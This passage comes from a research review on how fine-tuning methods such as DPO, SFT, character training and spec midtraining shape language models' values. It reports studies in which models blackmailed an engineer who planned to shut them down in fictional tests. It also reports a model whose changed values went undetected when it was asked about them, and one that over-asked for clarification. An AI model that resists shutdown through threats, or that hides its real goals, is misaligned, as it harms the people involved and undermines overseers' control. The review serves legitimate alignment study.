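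Training on only 4,000 pairs of existing data consistently moved the models towards the intended value, but it also affected other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the models' activations on example responses that followed or violated each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.45. A developer can therefore foresee some side effects before training by comparing activations, but not by looking for values that sound related.

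Targeting many principles at once, as a constitution does, is harder still. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 11,230 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using 58 of Anthropic's principles to guide the choice between responses. For each principle, another Llama model judged whether the tuned model or the starting model followed it better in answers to 300 new prompts.

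The tuned model won 63 percent of the comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 percent on caution with medical advice, but only 34 percent on respect for human rights and 25 percent on putting humanity first. Across all 58 principles it won 45.5 percent, so by this measure, training on the constitution made the model follow it slightly less well. Although the tuned model did not follow most of the principles meant to make it safe, it became safer in general, doing clearly better on separate tests of misuse and of resistance to prompts that try to bypass safety training.

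Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models follow specific prohibitions better than abstract, positive goals. Most of the best and worst results fit this pattern, but the principle with the lowest win rate, on ethical sensitivity, is one they classify as negative. The data may explain the results better. If the principles were equally common, each one guided fewer than 200 choices, and nobody had written the responses to differ in their concern for humanity. The judge was also a small model, and may be better at recognising aggression than respect for human rights.

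### Demonstrating a character, with reasons

Some developers try to teach a model the reasons for a behaviour, hoping it will apply them in situations where it has seen no examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In these tests, the model acts as an autonomous agent with a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, such as by threatening an engineer who plans to shut it down.

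Using SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declines to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 percent to 15 percent. The team then generated new responses to the same kind of situations, using temporary instructions that encouraged honesty and respect for rules. In these responses, the AI also declines but more often discusses the ethics of the choice. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

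A third dataset, much less like the test, contained ordinary conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the responses was crucial. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely.

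So fairly few examples can have a broad effect if they make the intended character clear, as the persona selection model would predict. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of other qualities that make a response good. The better responses may also have been more careful or more consistent, and the team didn't compare good and bad reasons for the same action.

Outside the large companies, *Open Character Training* (2025) used similar methods to give three open models 11 different personas. The AI-written training data included conversations in which the model reflects on its own character. These personas held up better than ones created with a prompt or by adjusting the model's activations. At OpenAI, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic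 scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects the training didn't cover and persisted under adversarial pressure. Both papers are evidence that training can instil broad traits, which is easier than giving one value a particular strength.

### Describing the values before chat tuning

Another approach is to train the model on descriptions of its intended values before it learns to be an assistant. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers use a language model to write articles, reports and stories about the intended behaviour, then train on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies this method to a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. It takes place between pretraining and chat tuning, and is meant to influence how the model generalises from later examples.

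A model that learns from balanced replies about car bans, housing and schools might learn to avoid controversy or to help people weigh the evidence, since either motive could produce those replies. The second motive should be more likely if the model has already read that its developer wants it to help people weigh evidence.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. The model can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the crew required by the charter was always the cheapest.

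On new cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second picked the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The documents had determined what each copy learned from identical examples. But the effect was easy to undo. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, to favour the opposite motive cut charter-following in the first copy to 13 percent and profit-seeking in the second to 46 percent. The first copy still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

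The documents also gave only limited help with rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. In another experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents that demonstrated those two clauses with ones that only described them. Most of these results come from a single run in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better training methods than the public ones they used.

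Google DeepMind tried a version of the method on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Its interpretability team wrote a short list of positive traits, trained the model on documents that describe Gemini as having them, and then trained it with SFT on conversations that demonstrate them. Nearly all of the demonstrations were single replies to requests for difficult advice. The tests were deliberately different from the demonstrations and included long conversations with a user whose delusions escalate, tasks that require tools, and an automated auditor that applies more pressure at each turn.

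The demonstrations made the traits hold up in these unfamiliar situations. The documents were harder to use. They taught the model to name the traits much better than SFT did, but the early versions often failed to show those traits in conversation. The team went many weeks without a positive result from the documents, partly because the training damaged the model's other abilities.

The model learned unintended behavior even from the successful demonstrations. To encourage it to check what a user wants before acting, the team wrote examples in which it asks for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" The team now searches its data for overly common patterns before training. It also tried a modified form of DPO, because the standard form mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely instead of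 making good ones more likely. The modified form was harder to tune than SFT and not consistently better.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect of such documents survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and that the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports much weaker results. The team trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, then taught both to reason about maths and code. The two models differed as expected on questions like those in the documents, but showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks with tools. On one test, the model that had read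 about bad AIs behaved better.

The disagreement may come from differences in both the documents and the later training. OpenAI's documents were scenarios about fictional AIs and didn't describe the model's own values, and the later stages included no safety training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. In Baines and colleagues' setting, reinforcement learning rewarded choices that fitted either motive, and the charter documents then made a difference of only 8 points, compared with 34 after SFT. Documents seem to work best when later training supports them, which is also when they are least needed.

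### Is the method coarse, or are the datasets vague?

Developers could gain a lot of control by collecting different preference pairs if ordinary datasets contain little information about values, but better data will not give them much more control if preference tuning is inherently coarse.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues had to drop 17 of their 66 values from the DPO experiment because six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, didn't contain enough pairs that clearly distinguished them. This is direct evidence that the datasets are vague about values. When there were enough pairs, training on them moved the model in the intended direction. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs did the same for stances. So when ordinary data barely change a model's values, as in Ali and colleagues' experiment with different groups of raters, that is weak evidence that preference tuning can't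 change them.

But clear data didn't give precise control over strength. The survey datasets specified both the opinion and its share of the examples, and the models still overshot on familiar questions by more than ten points on average. The change also wasn't confined to its target, since sycophancy and untrained values shifted too. Better pairs of the same kind probably wouldn't solve either problem completely.

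Much of this coarseness isn't specific to preference pairs. SFT exaggerated the survey mixtures too, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it had larger side effects than DPO. Any finite set of examples leaves open what the model should do elsewhere, so there the model follows its existing tendencies or an accidental regularity in the data. Written reasons and descriptions can narrow the possibilities, which is presumably why advice about dilemmas affected behaviour in tests that looked nothing like it.

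The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary preference datasets leave values mostly unchanged mainly because the data is vague, and that deliberate attempts miss the intended strength or change something else mainly because the method is coarse. The second conclusion is less certain because most of the evidence on strength comes from multiple-choice answers, where writing out the reasoning removed much of the error. Nobody has yet tried the same eleven mixtures with open-ended replies, where a model could express a 70–30 division of opinion within a single answer instead of picking a side.
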